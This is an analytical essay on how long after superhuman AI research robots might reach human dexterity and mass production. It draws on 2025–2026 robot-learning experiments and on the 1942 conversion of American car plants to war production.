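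*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) offers some support for Kokotajlo. Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but now expects automated AI research to produce AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Recent progress in areas where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics, did much to change his mind. That progress is good evidence that AI research could speed up, but weaker evidence about robots, because a robot has to spend time physically folding a shirt before anyone can judge the result, and checking a proof on a computer requires no such physical work.

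AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also uses that year, but for a different reason. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments deliberately delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

### Organisations as the limit

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan place the delay later, in human and organisational change, which they argue will set the pace of AI's effects more than capability does. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

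They don't give a date for capable robots, but their view implies that the conversion and growth stages, mainly, would take longer than the short-lag argument assumes. Even with a finished design, a manufacturer would have to reorganise its plants, and buyers would have to change how they work, train staff and decide who pays for accidents. If an AI wrote a perfect plan for all this, people would still have to carry it out. The lag after the AI milestone would therefore be longer, whether the milestone came in 2027 or 2035.

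The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a similar argument from experience with machines. He thinks that making something work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers, and that people wrongly assume supply chains, deployment and customer support will need no effort. Like Lee, he gives Waymo as an example. Its cars were still a small share of those in San Francisco, and one dropped him at the wrong place despite more than 20 minutes with customer support.

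*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a response to an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that people like the essay mainly because they want it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it is not evidence of how quickly a factory can change. Kokotajlo gives a better answer when he argues that wartime rates of conversion already reflect the obstacles to changing a factory.

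Another possible reply is that robot production can grow before robots reach every workplace, because a company that owns its factories can be its own first customer. In *Android Dreams*, Noumena starts by automating the jobs of workers in its own humanoid robot plants. OpenBrain could do the same with its car factories in *AI 2027*. Neither company has to persuade thousands of hospitals or building firms to adopt robots first.

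In Rudolf's scenario, politics affects who owns the robots more than how many there are. A 2033 American law stops robotics companies from selling services directly to consumers, and local businesses need a licence to rent out robots for jobs such as plumbing. The law exempts defence and mining. In 2034, robot makers worldwide still ship about three times as much robot labour as in 2033. The scenario is fiction, but it describes a plausible way for governments to protect local incomes without stopping factories.

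Self-supply is limited, though, because somebody has to pay for the robots. At the 2025 price, a million a month would cost $1.2 trillion a year. A very rich AI company might be able to pay for that many on its own at Todd's later price of $10,000 each. Until prices fell that far, production on this scale would need either a government ready to buy, as in wartime, or many ordinary customers. If it depended on customers, the slow changes that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe would hold back production as well as use.

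## Robot learning in 2025 and 2026 as a test of the software premise

The forecasts disagree sharply about how long robots will take to learn. Aschenbrenner assumes that robot learning is mainly an algorithms problem, while Rudolf and *Android Dreams* expect robots to need years of real-world practice.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured how much robots improve with more data, how well a general AI model can control a robot without being trained to, and how much robotics research today's coding agents can do alone. These measurements are only indirect evidence, because nobody can yet observe superhuman AI researchers working on robots.

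### How a robot foundation model works

Most robot foundation models begin as vision-language models, which have learned from images and text and can already tell a fridge from a cupboard. Developers then train them on recordings of robots. A person usually makes these recordings by operating a robot remotely while a computer stores the camera images, joint positions and commands. The model learns to predict the operator's next movements from the images and an instruction.

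Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent example from the company Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that a neural network adjusts during training, and it controls a robot in a repeating cycle:

1. The vision-language part takes in up to four camera views, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "open the fridge door".
2. A smaller network starts from random numbers and refines them in five steps into a sequence of 50 movements. On a robot that accepts 50 commands a second, this covers one second.
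3. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements, and the model then predicts a new sequence from fresh images.

Predicting a short sequence keeps the motion smooth, while starting again two or three times a second lets the robot correct its errors.

A model trained only to imitate people tends to copy their mistakes, and its training data contains few examples of how to recover from the mistakes it makes itself. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning on real tasks, with a person or a program scoring each attempt. Physical Intelligence used this method to train separate models for making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes.

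Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on the specialists' recordings, including failures. They labelled the recordings with speed, mistakes and a quality score from one to five, then prompted the trained model for top quality and no mistakes. The general model roughly matched the specialists, and it folded laundry and built boxes faster than they did. It did worse when the team left out either the labels or the robots' own attempts. The labelling shows how an algorithmic idea can make poor data useful, but robots still had to produce the data.

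The team also tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. It followed sequences of three to six instructions much more reliably than the company's earlier models. It folded a T-shirt with a pair of large, heavy arms, although its training data included no laundry folding with those arms. It did about as well as expert operators on their first attempts with them.

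### Why walking transfers better than folding

Physical practice is slow, so developers often rely on sim-to-real transfer, in which a robot's software is trained in a simulation that can run thousands of attempts a minute. Because no simulation is exact, they randomly vary friction, mass and motor strength during training. The software then has to cope with a range of conditions, which developers hope includes the real ones.

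Walking suits this method because the manufacturer knows the size and weight of every part of the robot, and most of the contact is between a foot and firm ground. If the simulated friction is slightly wrong, the foot slips a little and the next step can correct it. Handling objects is harder to simulate. A towel can crumple into countless shapes, and its behaviour depends on how it stretches and rubs against itself. Nobody has measured the weight or stiffness of an unfamiliar object to put into the simulation. Small errors also matter more, because a plug that is a few millimetres out of place doesn't go in.

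In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between simulated and physical performance, even with a rigid object. They asked three AI coding agents to program a robot to push a T-shaped block into a target position. All three succeeded in simulation, but two failed on the physical robot, where friction and the block's movement varied between attempts.

Some handling skills do transfer. *CaP-X* (2026) tested coding agents that write programs by combining ready-made commands for recognising objects and moving the arm. The best system came close to human reliability on several tasks, both in simulation and on real robots. This approach probably transfers better because the agent only has to choose the right commands, while existing software handles the details of movement.

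Walking is already a ready-made command of this kind. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, on a Unitree G1 humanoid. Astra sent speed commands to the manufacturer's walking controller and completed all three trials of turning, approaching a target and stopping. The software premise therefore depends mostly on whether robots can learn to use their hands.

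### How far more data helps

Researchers at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi collected more than 100,000 hours of recordings without robots, by having people do ordinary tasks with hand-held grippers fitted with cameras. The recordings capture movements that a robot gripper could copy. This method is cheaper than controlling robots remotely and covers many more places.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) trained several versions of the same model on different amounts of this data, up to 20,000 hours, and then gave each version identical training on robot recordings. It tested the versions on storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. They had practised these tasks, but not in the test locations or with the test objects.

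| Hours of hand-held recordings | Success rate in unfamiliar places |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

As the data grew from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, the failure rate fell from 47% to 25%, or by roughly a fifth with each doubling. If that continued, reaching 99% success would take about 15 more doublings, or around 700 million hours. Four tasks are a weak basis for such a long extrapolation, but the result gives an idea of how much the algorithms would have to improve. A method that got ten times as much from each hour would still need about 70 million hours. To avoid collecting data on that scale, AI researchers would need a method whose failure rate falls much faster as data grows, or a way to get the missing knowledge from another source.

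Success also rose from 61% to 79% as the model grew from 2.6 billion to 10.5 billion parameters. Xiaomi's researchers still call the amount of data the main bottleneck, because more data reduced prediction errors by more than a larger model did. That is true of their method, but their results don't show what a better method could do.

The large dataset also made new jobs easier to learn. With an average of nine hours of recordings for each of four unfamiliar tasks, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* succeeded 75% of the time, against 40% for π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model. Nine hours of recordings is far less than the months that each job takes in *Android Dreams*, but a 75% success rate is much too low for most workplaces.

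### A general AI model as a robot controller

The best evidence for the software premise comes from GPT-6 Astra. On RoboDojo, a set of simulated handling tasks, Xiaomi's model set a record in July 2026 with a success rate of 13.9%. By September, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) had measured 22.5% for Astra without any demonstrations, about three percentage points above the best public robot model then. Astra scored only 15.6% with a different control set-up, so its small lead is uncertain. It is still remarkable that a general model could compete with models trained on thousands of hours of robot data.

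*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) compared Astra with π0.5 on tasks from five other sets of simulations, with no demonstrations or task-specific training for either. Astra completed every task that π0.5 did, plus others.

Its lead was larger on tasks that require a robot to remember what it has seen. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 simulated attempts, or 92.1%. The best trained robot model on the public leaderboard scored 60.8%, and its developers reached 75.5% with nine times more training data. The systems differed in other ways, but on these tasks a better general model seems to have helped more than much more robot data did.

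All these simulators pause while Astra works out what to do. The joint research team also tested it on eight physical robot set-ups, where time keeps running. They gave it written information, such as details of the cameras, joint limits and safety rules, and sometimes advice on where to grasp an object, but no demonstrations.

| Task on physical robots | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
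| Folding cloth, on one type of arm | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug, on three robots | 0 of 11 |

Astra was also very slow. On RoboDojo, the standard limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement, but Astra needed an average of 55 minutes of computation. It would have to run roughly 40 to 400 times faster to keep up with the robot. On the physical G1, a single handling trial took more than an hour, and Astra spent about 90% of that time deliberating. In a simulated kitchen that kept running while Astra deliberated, it correctly decided to turn off the burner under an egg, but too late to stop the egg from charring.

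Automated AI researchers might solve this problem quickly. The 10- to 100-fold speed-up that Aschenbrenner hoped for would close much of the gap. Another approach is for Astra to supervise a faster robot model. In the joint team's RoboDojo tests, π0.5 succeeded 6.9% of the time on its own. When Astra reviewed and corrected π0.5's planned movements four at a time, the success rate rose to 25.8%, higher than either model achieved alone. Adding demonstrations for Astra to study raised it to 54.2%, but used about seven times as many tokens.

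Whether a general model still needs demonstrations seems to depend on the task. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) tested Astra on 36 difficult handling problems. Astra solved 11.1% without demonstrations and 50% with them. On one task with two mugs, its success rate rose from 0% to 100%. In a pilot study for *VICTR* (2026), ten demonstrations made almost no difference. Astra put a square piece on a peg in 20% of attempts with or without them, and never completed a sorting task.

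Demonstrations probably help when the model doesn't know how to hold an object or what order to do things in, and help less when it knows what to do but can't move precisely enough. *VICTR* concludes that Astra already plans well but is limited by physical execution, where models trained specifically for robots still have an advantage.

### AI agents doing the robotics research

The short-lag argument relies on AI being good at robotics research, which is a different skill from controlling a robot. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much Claude, the company's AI model, could help beginners program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. Eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, split into two teams. The team that could use Claude needed about half as much time as the other.

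Less than a year later, in the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, which worked with almost no human help. The model took under ten minutes to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed, compared with about three hours for the team with Claude and six for the other. The improvement came from general progress in AI, since Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve the model's robotics skills.

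These four tasks were mostly ordinary programming, such as connecting to a camera. Claude could also steer the dog behind the ball, but it couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. The human beginners had also failed to program this, though a more experienced colleague managed it. Ilie and colleagues point out that none of the tasks involved designing low-level motor control, so a twentyfold speed-up in this experiment doesn't imply one for robotics as a whole.

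Xiao and colleagues came closer to testing the premise. They built eight stations, each with two robot arms, a computer and a coding agent. People first helped the agents set up each task with safety limits, a way to reset the scene and an automatic test for success. Setup required a few minutes of example recordings and some human judgement of the results. The agents then worked alone. They read research papers, changed the training code, tried it on the robots and copied good ideas from one another.

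The robots learned to put pins into 4 mm holes, seat a graphics card in its socket and cut a zip tie. They reached a 99% success rate on several tasks, but they were allowed eight retries. If attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded on only 40% of them would score about 99% under this rule. The pin task had a stricter target of 50 successes in a row.

One agent with one robot needed about five hours to master the T-shaped block, while eight agents with eight robots needed about two. At that rate, a group of eight working continuously could learn a thousand such tasks in about 12 weeks, if setting up each task took no extra time. These agents were well short of superhuman, so the result strongly supports the idea that AI can quickly teach robots individual skills. General dexterity is harder because a robot must handle jobs that nobody has set up in advance.

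The experiment also shows how physical work limits the speed-up. Eight times as many robots made learning only about 2.5 times faster, partly because the agents spent more time reading each other's results while their robots sat idle. If the pattern held, a tenfold speed-up would take nearly 200 robots. Better AI researchers could waste less robot time, but each trial would still last as long as the robot's movements take.

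### Brooks's case about touch and hands

Rodney Brooks thinks most companies are collecting the wrong data for teaching robots dexterity. His September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that videos of people's hands leave out what the hands feel. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to pick up and light a match. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

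Brooks argues that software could learn speech, images and language from huge datasets only because people already knew how to record those signals. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs, and cameras and writing had done similar jobs for images and language. People have never had a comparable way to record touch, transmit it and play it back. If Brooks is right, a superhuman AI researcher couldn't find the missing information about touch in existing recordings, however good its algorithms were.

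Brooks also argues that robot hands themselves are inadequate, because nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industrial work. The standard robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, much as it was in the 1960s. He concludes that even minimally dexterous humanoids are more than ten years from their first profitable use.

His company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to answer investors who prefer humanoids, so he has a stake in the argument. He bases his ten-year estimate on how long new technology has taken to get from the laboratory to customers. That history reflects the speed of human researchers, so the estimate is weak evidence about what superhuman AI researchers could do. His point about missing data is much harder to dismiss.

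Later results answer part of it. Brooks cites a proposed "Olympics" for humanoids, a list of 15 household chores that any eight-year-old could do. Seven months later, π0.7 could make a peanut butter sandwich and turn a shirt inside out, tasks that Physical Intelligence had tried in its own "Robot Olympics", apparently based on the same list. π0.7 used simple two-fingered grippers and learned from camera images and joint positions. The match experiment can also be read more hopefully, since the woman did eventually light the match. Missing touch made her slow and clumsy, but a cheap robot that works all night might be useful even if it is slow.

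Robots can also get some information about touch from their motors. The agents in Xiao and colleagues' experiment used the turning force in the gripper to detect when an object was slipping and to avoid squeezing too hard, and they found these signals crucial for precise tasks. Brooks quotes an estimate that robots trained on demonstrations are accurate to within 1 to 3 cm. The robots in Xiao and colleagues' experiment got pins into 4 mm holes, which required much more precision, but they did it on a fixed workbench after practising that one task.

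Astra's failures fit Brooks's account better. In one simulation it closed its fingers on a mug and wrongly inferred that it had made contact. It never managed to insert a plug on a physical robot. When it controlled a five-fingered hand, the joints stalled under load and heated to 62°C because Astra had no direct measure of the strain it was causing. Both attempts at collecting flowers ended when another robot's torso overheated. These faults support Brooks's view that robots need to feel forces as well as see objects, although software with better sensors might have avoided some of them.

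At least one problem with the hands came from software. A pair of dexterous hands failed in all three attempts to grasp a toy when Astra had to work out the finger movements itself. The same hands succeeded in all three attempts when they used grasping movements that a person had written.

Reliability over a long shift is a stricter test than any of these experiments. A robot that does one task a minute makes 480 attempts in eight hours. At Xiaomi's 75% success rate it would fail 120 times, and at 99% it would fail about five times. If a person has to fix each failure, one worker could look after many robots at 99% but very few at 75%. None of these results shows how often a robot would break down after months of work.

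### Three possibilities and their effect on the lag

These experiments leave three main possibilities for what robots still need. The estimates below are for the learning stage, counted from the arrival of the first superhuman AI researcher.

| What robots need | Best evidence for it | Likely length of the learning stage |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms, with existing data | Astra's results without robot demonstrations | Weeks to months, or already finished |
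| Far more real-world data | Xiaomi's steady gains from more recordings | About one to two years |
| New hands and touch sensors | Failures at plug insertion and judging contact | Several years, with repeated redesign |

If better algorithms are enough, Aschenbrenner is right about the learning stage. General models have improved so quickly that robots might learn most useful skills before the first superhuman AI researcher arrives. The lag between that AI and the first robots that match human dexterity would then be almost entirely the time needed to design and test the machines.

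A need for more data would cause a shorter delay than it first appears. Recording 700 million hours in a year would take about 350,000 people using hand-held grippers full time. At $20 an hour, their wages would total $14 billion, which a large AI company or a government could afford. Hiring people and making the devices might take another year, but a company could start before it had superhuman AI researchers. If AI also coached a million factory workers through cameras, as Kokotajlo and Forethought suggest, the cameras would record about 2 billion hours of video a year, but no touch data.

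A delay of one or two years would easily fit Aschenbrenner's "few years", but it would be too long for the three months between first designs and human dexterity in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, unless most of the data already existed.

The need for new hardware would cause the longest delay, because engineers would have to design a hand, build it and find out how soon it wears out before anyone could record much useful data with it. Recordings from two-fingered grippers would be only partly useful, since they don't show what five sensitive fingers should do. Superhuman researchers could design better hands in fewer attempts, but they couldn't train a robot on the feel of an object until a sensor had measured it.

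Whether better software is enough may depend on the job. A robot with simple grippers could probably learn to move parts, load machines and pack boxes with better algorithms and a moderate amount of new data. Matching human dexterity across most manual tasks seems much more likely to require better hands. The lag to a useful factory robot could therefore be a year or two even if the lag to human-level dexterity is much longer. That would support the short-lag argument, because the first converted car plants need robots that can do factory work, and few factory jobs are as varied as housework.

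### Whether robot fleets will supply the data by 2027

*AI 2027* assumes that large robot fleets will supply record amounts of data by 2027. The assumption about data looks safe, since even a modest fleet could set a new record. Fifty robots each working 2,000 hours would record as much in a year as Xiaomi's whole collection of hand-held recordings.

The assumption about large fleets is more doubtful. Xiaomi trained its model on about 7,200 hours of data from its own robots, less than a tenth of what it collected with hand-held grippers. Collecting 700 million hours of robot data in a year would take 350,000 robots working one shift, or about 90,000 working almost continuously. Denain and Rivière give a figure of 16,000 humanoids for 2025, so production would have to grow very quickly for fleets of that size to be at work in 2027.

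More hours of data from a fleet would also be less useful if every robot did the same job. Xiaomi's researchers say that recordings from remotely controlled robots are repetitive and cover few tasks and places. Ten thousand robots that moved boxes all year would learn very little about handling wiring or cloth. Hand-held grippers and videos of people at work can provide more variety, and companies can collect both without waiting for robot production to grow.

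Developers may therefore have the data that *AI 2027* projects by 2027, but without the robot fleets. The data would help the scenario's AIs learn movements, but they would have few records of how robots wear out and break down in daily use, which they would need to design a robot worth producing at a rate of a million a month.

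## The conversion of American car plants to war production in 1942

Once a robot can do factory work, millions of copies still have to be built, and the short-lag forecasts assume that car plants would build them. Todd and *AI 2027* both cite the Second World War as a precedent, when American carmakers stopped making cars and produced tanks, aircraft engines and bombers. The war shows that industry can grow very fast under pressure. It is weaker evidence for fast conversion, because the two best-known examples, Ford's bombers and Chrysler's tanks, came from newly built factories. Ford took 39 months to go from its first plan to its peak rate, and Chrysler took 28 months from its contract.

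### The Reuther plan

In 1940 American car plants ran at about half their maximum output over a whole year, according to Walter Reuther, who led the General Motors department of the United Automobile Workers union. In a radio address that December, preserved in *Speeches; Aircraft Production* (1940), he proposed using the spare capacity to build 500 fighter planes a day. He thought this would need six months of preparation, while new aircraft and engine factories would take 18 months to two years.

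A board of government, management and union representatives would survey the idle machines in every plant. Its engineers would then break down the blueprints of a single standard fighter and assign each part to a plant that could make it. For example, a General Motors body plant in Cleveland had huge presses that stood idle half the time. Workers would assemble the engines in an empty car factory in Detroit and finish the planes in cheap hangars beside nearby airports. Carmakers would postpone their new models to free enough toolmakers.

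The head of Reuther's union federation put the target at about 150,000 fighters a year, according to the Auckland Star (1940). American factories made fewer than 39,000 even in 1944, their best year. The union's own list of objections, from January 1941, included an estimate that 500 planes a day would take roughly a million workers, more than twice as many as the whole car industry employed. Other objections were that an aircraft engine had to deliver over 1,000 horsepower, compared with about 100 for a car engine, and that carmakers' forging hammers were too weak to make the aircraft engine's aluminium parts.

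The main dispute was over what share of machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal, could switch to war work. Carmakers said 10% to 15%, while toolmakers and union leaders said 50%. By June 1942 the figure was about 66%, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces. The chapter concludes that the carmakers had underestimated what they could convert, but that it is doubtful they could have built so many planes without making fewer cars. The air forces also needed bombers more than fighters, and combat experience kept changing the designs that Reuther wanted to standardise.

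The 66% figure covers every kind of war work, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. In 1941 more than half of the car industry's military output was vehicles and vehicle parts, which needed little or no conversion. A carmaker could keep most of its tools if it switched to army trucks, but might keep far fewer if it switched to aircraft or robots.

### The halt of car production

Government officials dropped the Reuther plan in January 1941. Carmakers were enjoying their best market since 1929, and none would convert its plants unless its competitors did the same. The government therefore gave them new factories and tools for their military contracts. In May, mainly to save metal, it ordered a 20% cut in car production for the model year starting in August, and it later raised the cut to about 43%. Carmakers used the months before the cut to build more cars than ever.

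After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the government halted all production of passenger cars and light trucks at the end of January 1942. By June, five months later, the industry had finished most of its conversion. *Procurement* (Crawford and Cook 1952), a set of official Army statistics, records that the value of War Department deliveries rose 52% between the first and second quarters of 1942, the largest quarterly rise of the war.

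The five-month figure, which most favours a fast conversion to robots, leaves out a lot of earlier work. Carmakers already had a $4 billion military programme when Japan attacked, and had been building engine plants since 1940. Some of their new factories were still under construction in June 1942, and most of those making aircraft did not reach full production until 1943. Reuther thought even this pace was too slow. A newspaper report in *Debate; Reuther Plan* (1942) describes his public argument with the president of General Motors that March over whether the industry had converted as fast as it could.

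### How much came from converted lines

New and enlarged plants produced most of the aircraft. Twelve factories that aircraft companies owned before the war, all greatly enlarged, made more than half of all airframes (aircraft without their engines) by weight between 1940 and 1944. New assembly plants made a little over 35%.

Car companies assembled relatively few complete planes. According to *The Production Record*, another chapter of the official history, Ford accounted for 6.2% of airframe weight and a General Motors division for 2.4%. The car industry contributed much more as a supplier, making nearly all of the roughly 30% of airframe weight that came from subcontractors.

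Engines were the car industry's greatest success, and it made more than half of them. The industry also did most of this work in new buildings. Buick, Chevrolet, Dodge, Ford and Studebaker all built new engine plants and together produced about 34% of the 802,000 engines that the military accepted. Packard converted an unused factory in Detroit and produced about 7%.

Converting a car-engine factory to full production of aircraft engines took about 23 months, roughly as long as building a new plant, because the special machinery took as long to make as a new factory did to build. Conversion was usually faster for other products, though machinery still cost more than buildings. Machinery accounted for 61% of the money spent on aircraft plants under the air force's control, and buildings for 35%. The government paid for 89% of all wartime investment in aircraft plants.

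How quickly a car plant could start making robots therefore depends largely on how much of its equipment would still be useful. A company that had to replace most of the machines would gain a building, a power supply and a trained workforce, but could still wait a long time for its first robot.

### Willow Run

Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, sketched a mile-long bomber factory in January 1941. *World's Largest Industrial Plant Drew Tens of Thousands to Willow Run* (1987), a local newspaper's history, quotes his memoir on the plan to build a bomber an hour. Ford didn't have to design the plane, the B-24, because another company, Consolidated, already had. A prototype had flown in 1939.

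Willow Run, near Detroit, started making parts in September 1941 and finished its first complete bomber a year later. The plant assembled only 56 complete planes in 1942 and 37 in January 1943, according to SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*.

Ford had tried to build bombers like cars, with expensive tools made for a fixed design. But the government kept changing the B-24's design, and each change meant altering the assembly line. *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, from The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, says critics nicknamed the factory "Will it Run". Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war production, visited twice and was unimpressed by the explanations. In September 1943 the air force's purchasing command seriously suggested that the government take over the plant's management.

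Willow Run reached its target of one bomber an hour in April 1944, when it completed 453 bombers in 468 working hours. The official history instead gives a peak of 428, in August. By the museum's date, Ford took 20 months to go from the sketch to the first bomber and another 19 to reach the target. Counting from the government's contracts for related assembly plants, in February and March 1941, would shorten the total by a month or two.

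Once Willow Run's main problems were solved, its output rose about twelvefold between January 1943 and April 1944, doubling roughly every four months. In 1944 the plant produced more airframe weight than any other American factory. A robot plant could similarly produce little for a year or more after its first machine and then increase output very quickly.

Robot makers could avoid some of Ford's trouble by correcting faults in software. They would still have to change the production line if joints wore out too soon or a hand proved too weak, and these are the faults most likely to appear once thousands of robots are at work. The air force's solution was to let factories keep producing a standard plane and then modify it at separate centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak.

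### The Detroit tank arsenal

Chrysler started with even less experience. When William Knudsen, who was organising defence production, asked the company's president whether it could make tanks, he reportedly said yes and then asked where he could see one. *Enough and On Time* (Bos and Talbot, 2001) explains that Chrysler had idle factory space but wanted to keep it for cars, and didn't want to own a tank factory after the war. The government therefore paid for a new plant on farmland north of Detroit, and Chrysler ran it.

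Chrysler and the Army signed the contract on 15 August 1940. A news report from that day, *American Tanks*, expected production to begin within 13 months. The company beat this comfortably:

| Date | Milestone | Months after contract |
|---|---|---|
| September 1940 | Builders begin preparing the site | 1 |
| January 1941 | Workers move in heavy machinery before the last wall is up | 5 |
| April 1941 | First tank runs | 8 |
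| Early December 1941 | 500th tank leaves the plant | 16 |
| December 1942 | Peak output of 907 tanks in a month | 28 |

Chrysler saved time by building its tank factory while engineers developed the tank, the M3. The M3 was larger than the Army's existing tank, which was already obsolete. This is the closest wartime parallel to designing a new robot while preparing its factory.

The M3 tank was rushed into production with serious flaws, and Chrysler's plant replaced it with the Sherman in July 1942 without stopping production. This suggests that a company could start with an imperfect robot and introduce a better one later.

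The plant mainly did final assembly, using parts from more than 700 suppliers. It needed over 1,000 machine tools and about 8,500 special holding devices and guides, and Chrysler's president said after the war that it had never had all the equipment its schedules required.

### How fast output grew

*The Production Record* gives the following totals for American military aircraft. (Another of its tables gives 6,086 for 1940, which barely affects the growth rate.)

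| Year | Aircraft | Growth on previous year | Airframe weight, million pounds | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | – | 25 | – |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 3.2 times | 90 | 3.7 times |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 2.5 times | 315 | 3.5 times |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8 times | 759 | 2.4 times |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 times | 1,101 | 1.5 times |

The number of aircraft rose sixteenfold in four years, doubling once a year on average. Their total weight rose 45-fold, doubling about every nine months. Weight is a better measure of the work involved because factories were moving from small trainers to heavy bombers.

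The slowdown in 1944 is weak evidence of how fast factories can grow, because by then the military had almost as many planes as it wanted and was cutting orders, and the country had more factory space than it needed.

Kokotajlo guessed that combat aircraft production rose about tenfold in the first one or two years. According to these totals, it rose 8.3-fold between 1940 and 1942, so his guess was nearly right for two years of growth. But that averages only 2.9-fold a year, far below the tenfold annual growth he suggested for robots in a wartime economy without superintelligence.

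Denain and Rivière compare growth before and after several sudden increases in demand. The doubling times below follow from their annual figures.

| Product | Annual growth before | Annual growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighters | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| American tanks | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| American synthetic rubber | About 1 | 4.65 times | 5 months |
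| Soviet tanks | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 times | 16 months |

The American wartime figures describe the early surge better than the whole war, because growth slowed. Official fighter totals grew 2.4-fold in 1942, 2.2-fold in 1943 and 1.6-fold in 1944. Tank deliveries rose only from 25,000 in 1942 to 29,500 in 1943, according to Crawford and Cook.

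Synthetic rubber is perhaps the closest match for humanoid robots, because the industry started from almost nothing. It grew very fast, but still took four years to build, even with generous government funding. Artillery shells are a more recent warning. Governments badly wanted them after Russia invaded Ukraine, but didn't convert their economies to make them, and output grew much more slowly than American tank production had.

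Denain and Rivière apply the wartime acceleration to humanoid robots, assuming that demand jumps at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 a year. Three years later, output would be 10 to 30 million a year. They favor a lower range because history doesn't show whether robot factories and the supply of parts could expand that fast.

### What carries over to robots

Better management is the strongest reason to expect robot production to expand faster than wartime production did. The five largest airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees each in 1938 to more than 100,000 in 1943, and they couldn't find experienced managers and engineers fast enough. According to a study cited in *The Production Record*, this shortage was one of the main limits on the speed of the expansion. Superhuman AI could supply as many managers as a factory needed. Better methods also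 had a large effect during the war. The total weight of airframes produced rose 45-fold, while floor space rose perhaps twelvefold and the workforce sixteenfold.

In March 1943 the chairman of the Aircraft Production Board blamed late deliveries mainly on poor management, while the air force blamed shortages of materials, especially aluminium. Both explanations were partly right. Some companies hoarded metal that others urgently needed, and deliveries became smoother once the government introduced a better system for allocating it. An AI that tracked every supplier could have fixed the allocation problem sooner.

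It would have had more trouble with machine tools. The government wanted a bomber plant in Omaha fully equipped by January 1942, but the plant had only half its tools by then. Better planning can send scarce tools to the right factory, but somebody still has to make more.

Denain and Rivière also think the value of replacing manual labour with robots could exceed the economic stakes in any of their historical cases, which would attract more money and give companies stronger reasons to solve shortages. But money might not be enough. In 1940, carmakers turned down military work that would have interrupted car sales because they feared losing customers to competitors. A very rich AI company could avoid this problem by buying some of the carmakers' factories, as OpenBrain begins to do in *AI 2027*.

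But buying factories wouldn't give it the government's wartime powers. Officials stopped civilian production across the industry, decided who received scarce metal, and kept key technicians out of the armed forces. They also paid for factories that private investors considered too risky. A government-backed robot programme might have some of these powers, but a purely commercial one would have to outbid other buyers for tools and materials.

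Wartime manufacturers also had the advantage of working from existing designs. Ford received a bomber that had already flown, and Packard built an established British engine. Ford's Willow Run plant still took more than three years to reach its target. A completely new robot would probably need more changes after production began, unless AI designers could predict almost all of its faults.

The aircraft industry also had a head start. British and French orders had paid for larger factories since before the United States entered the war, and may have brought peak production forward by as much as a year. Existing aircraft plants then sustained production through 1942 while the new ones were being prepared. None of the combat-aircraft plants that the government had authorised after June 1940 had delivered a plane by Pearl Harbor. Makers of humanoid robots have a much smaller industry to build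 on.

Output at the two wartime plants also gives reason to doubt estimates of robot production based on weight, such as Shulman's and Todd's. In its best month the Detroit arsenal produced about five tons of tank per worker. Willow Run, with 42,000 workers at its peak, averaged less than 200 pounds of airframe per worker each month in 1944. The comparison is rough because Willow Run made far more of its own parts, but the roughly fiftyfold gap suggests that some machines take far more work per kilogram than others. Todd's allowance of twice as much processing for robots as for cars could easily be too small. If robots needed ten times more work than he allowed, making a million a month would take nearly 30% of the world's car-making capacity instead of 3%.

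### The wartime durations at five times the speed

*AI 2027* assumes that a million superintelligences could run a conversion about five times faster than people did in the war. Dividing the real durations by five gives:

| Wartime example | Actual months | Months at five times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Halt of car production to most of the conversion finished | 5 | 1 |
| Detroit arsenal, contract to first tank | 8 | 1.6 |
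| Detroit arsenal, contract to peak month | 28 | 5.6 |
| Willow Run, sketch to first bomber | 20 | 4 |
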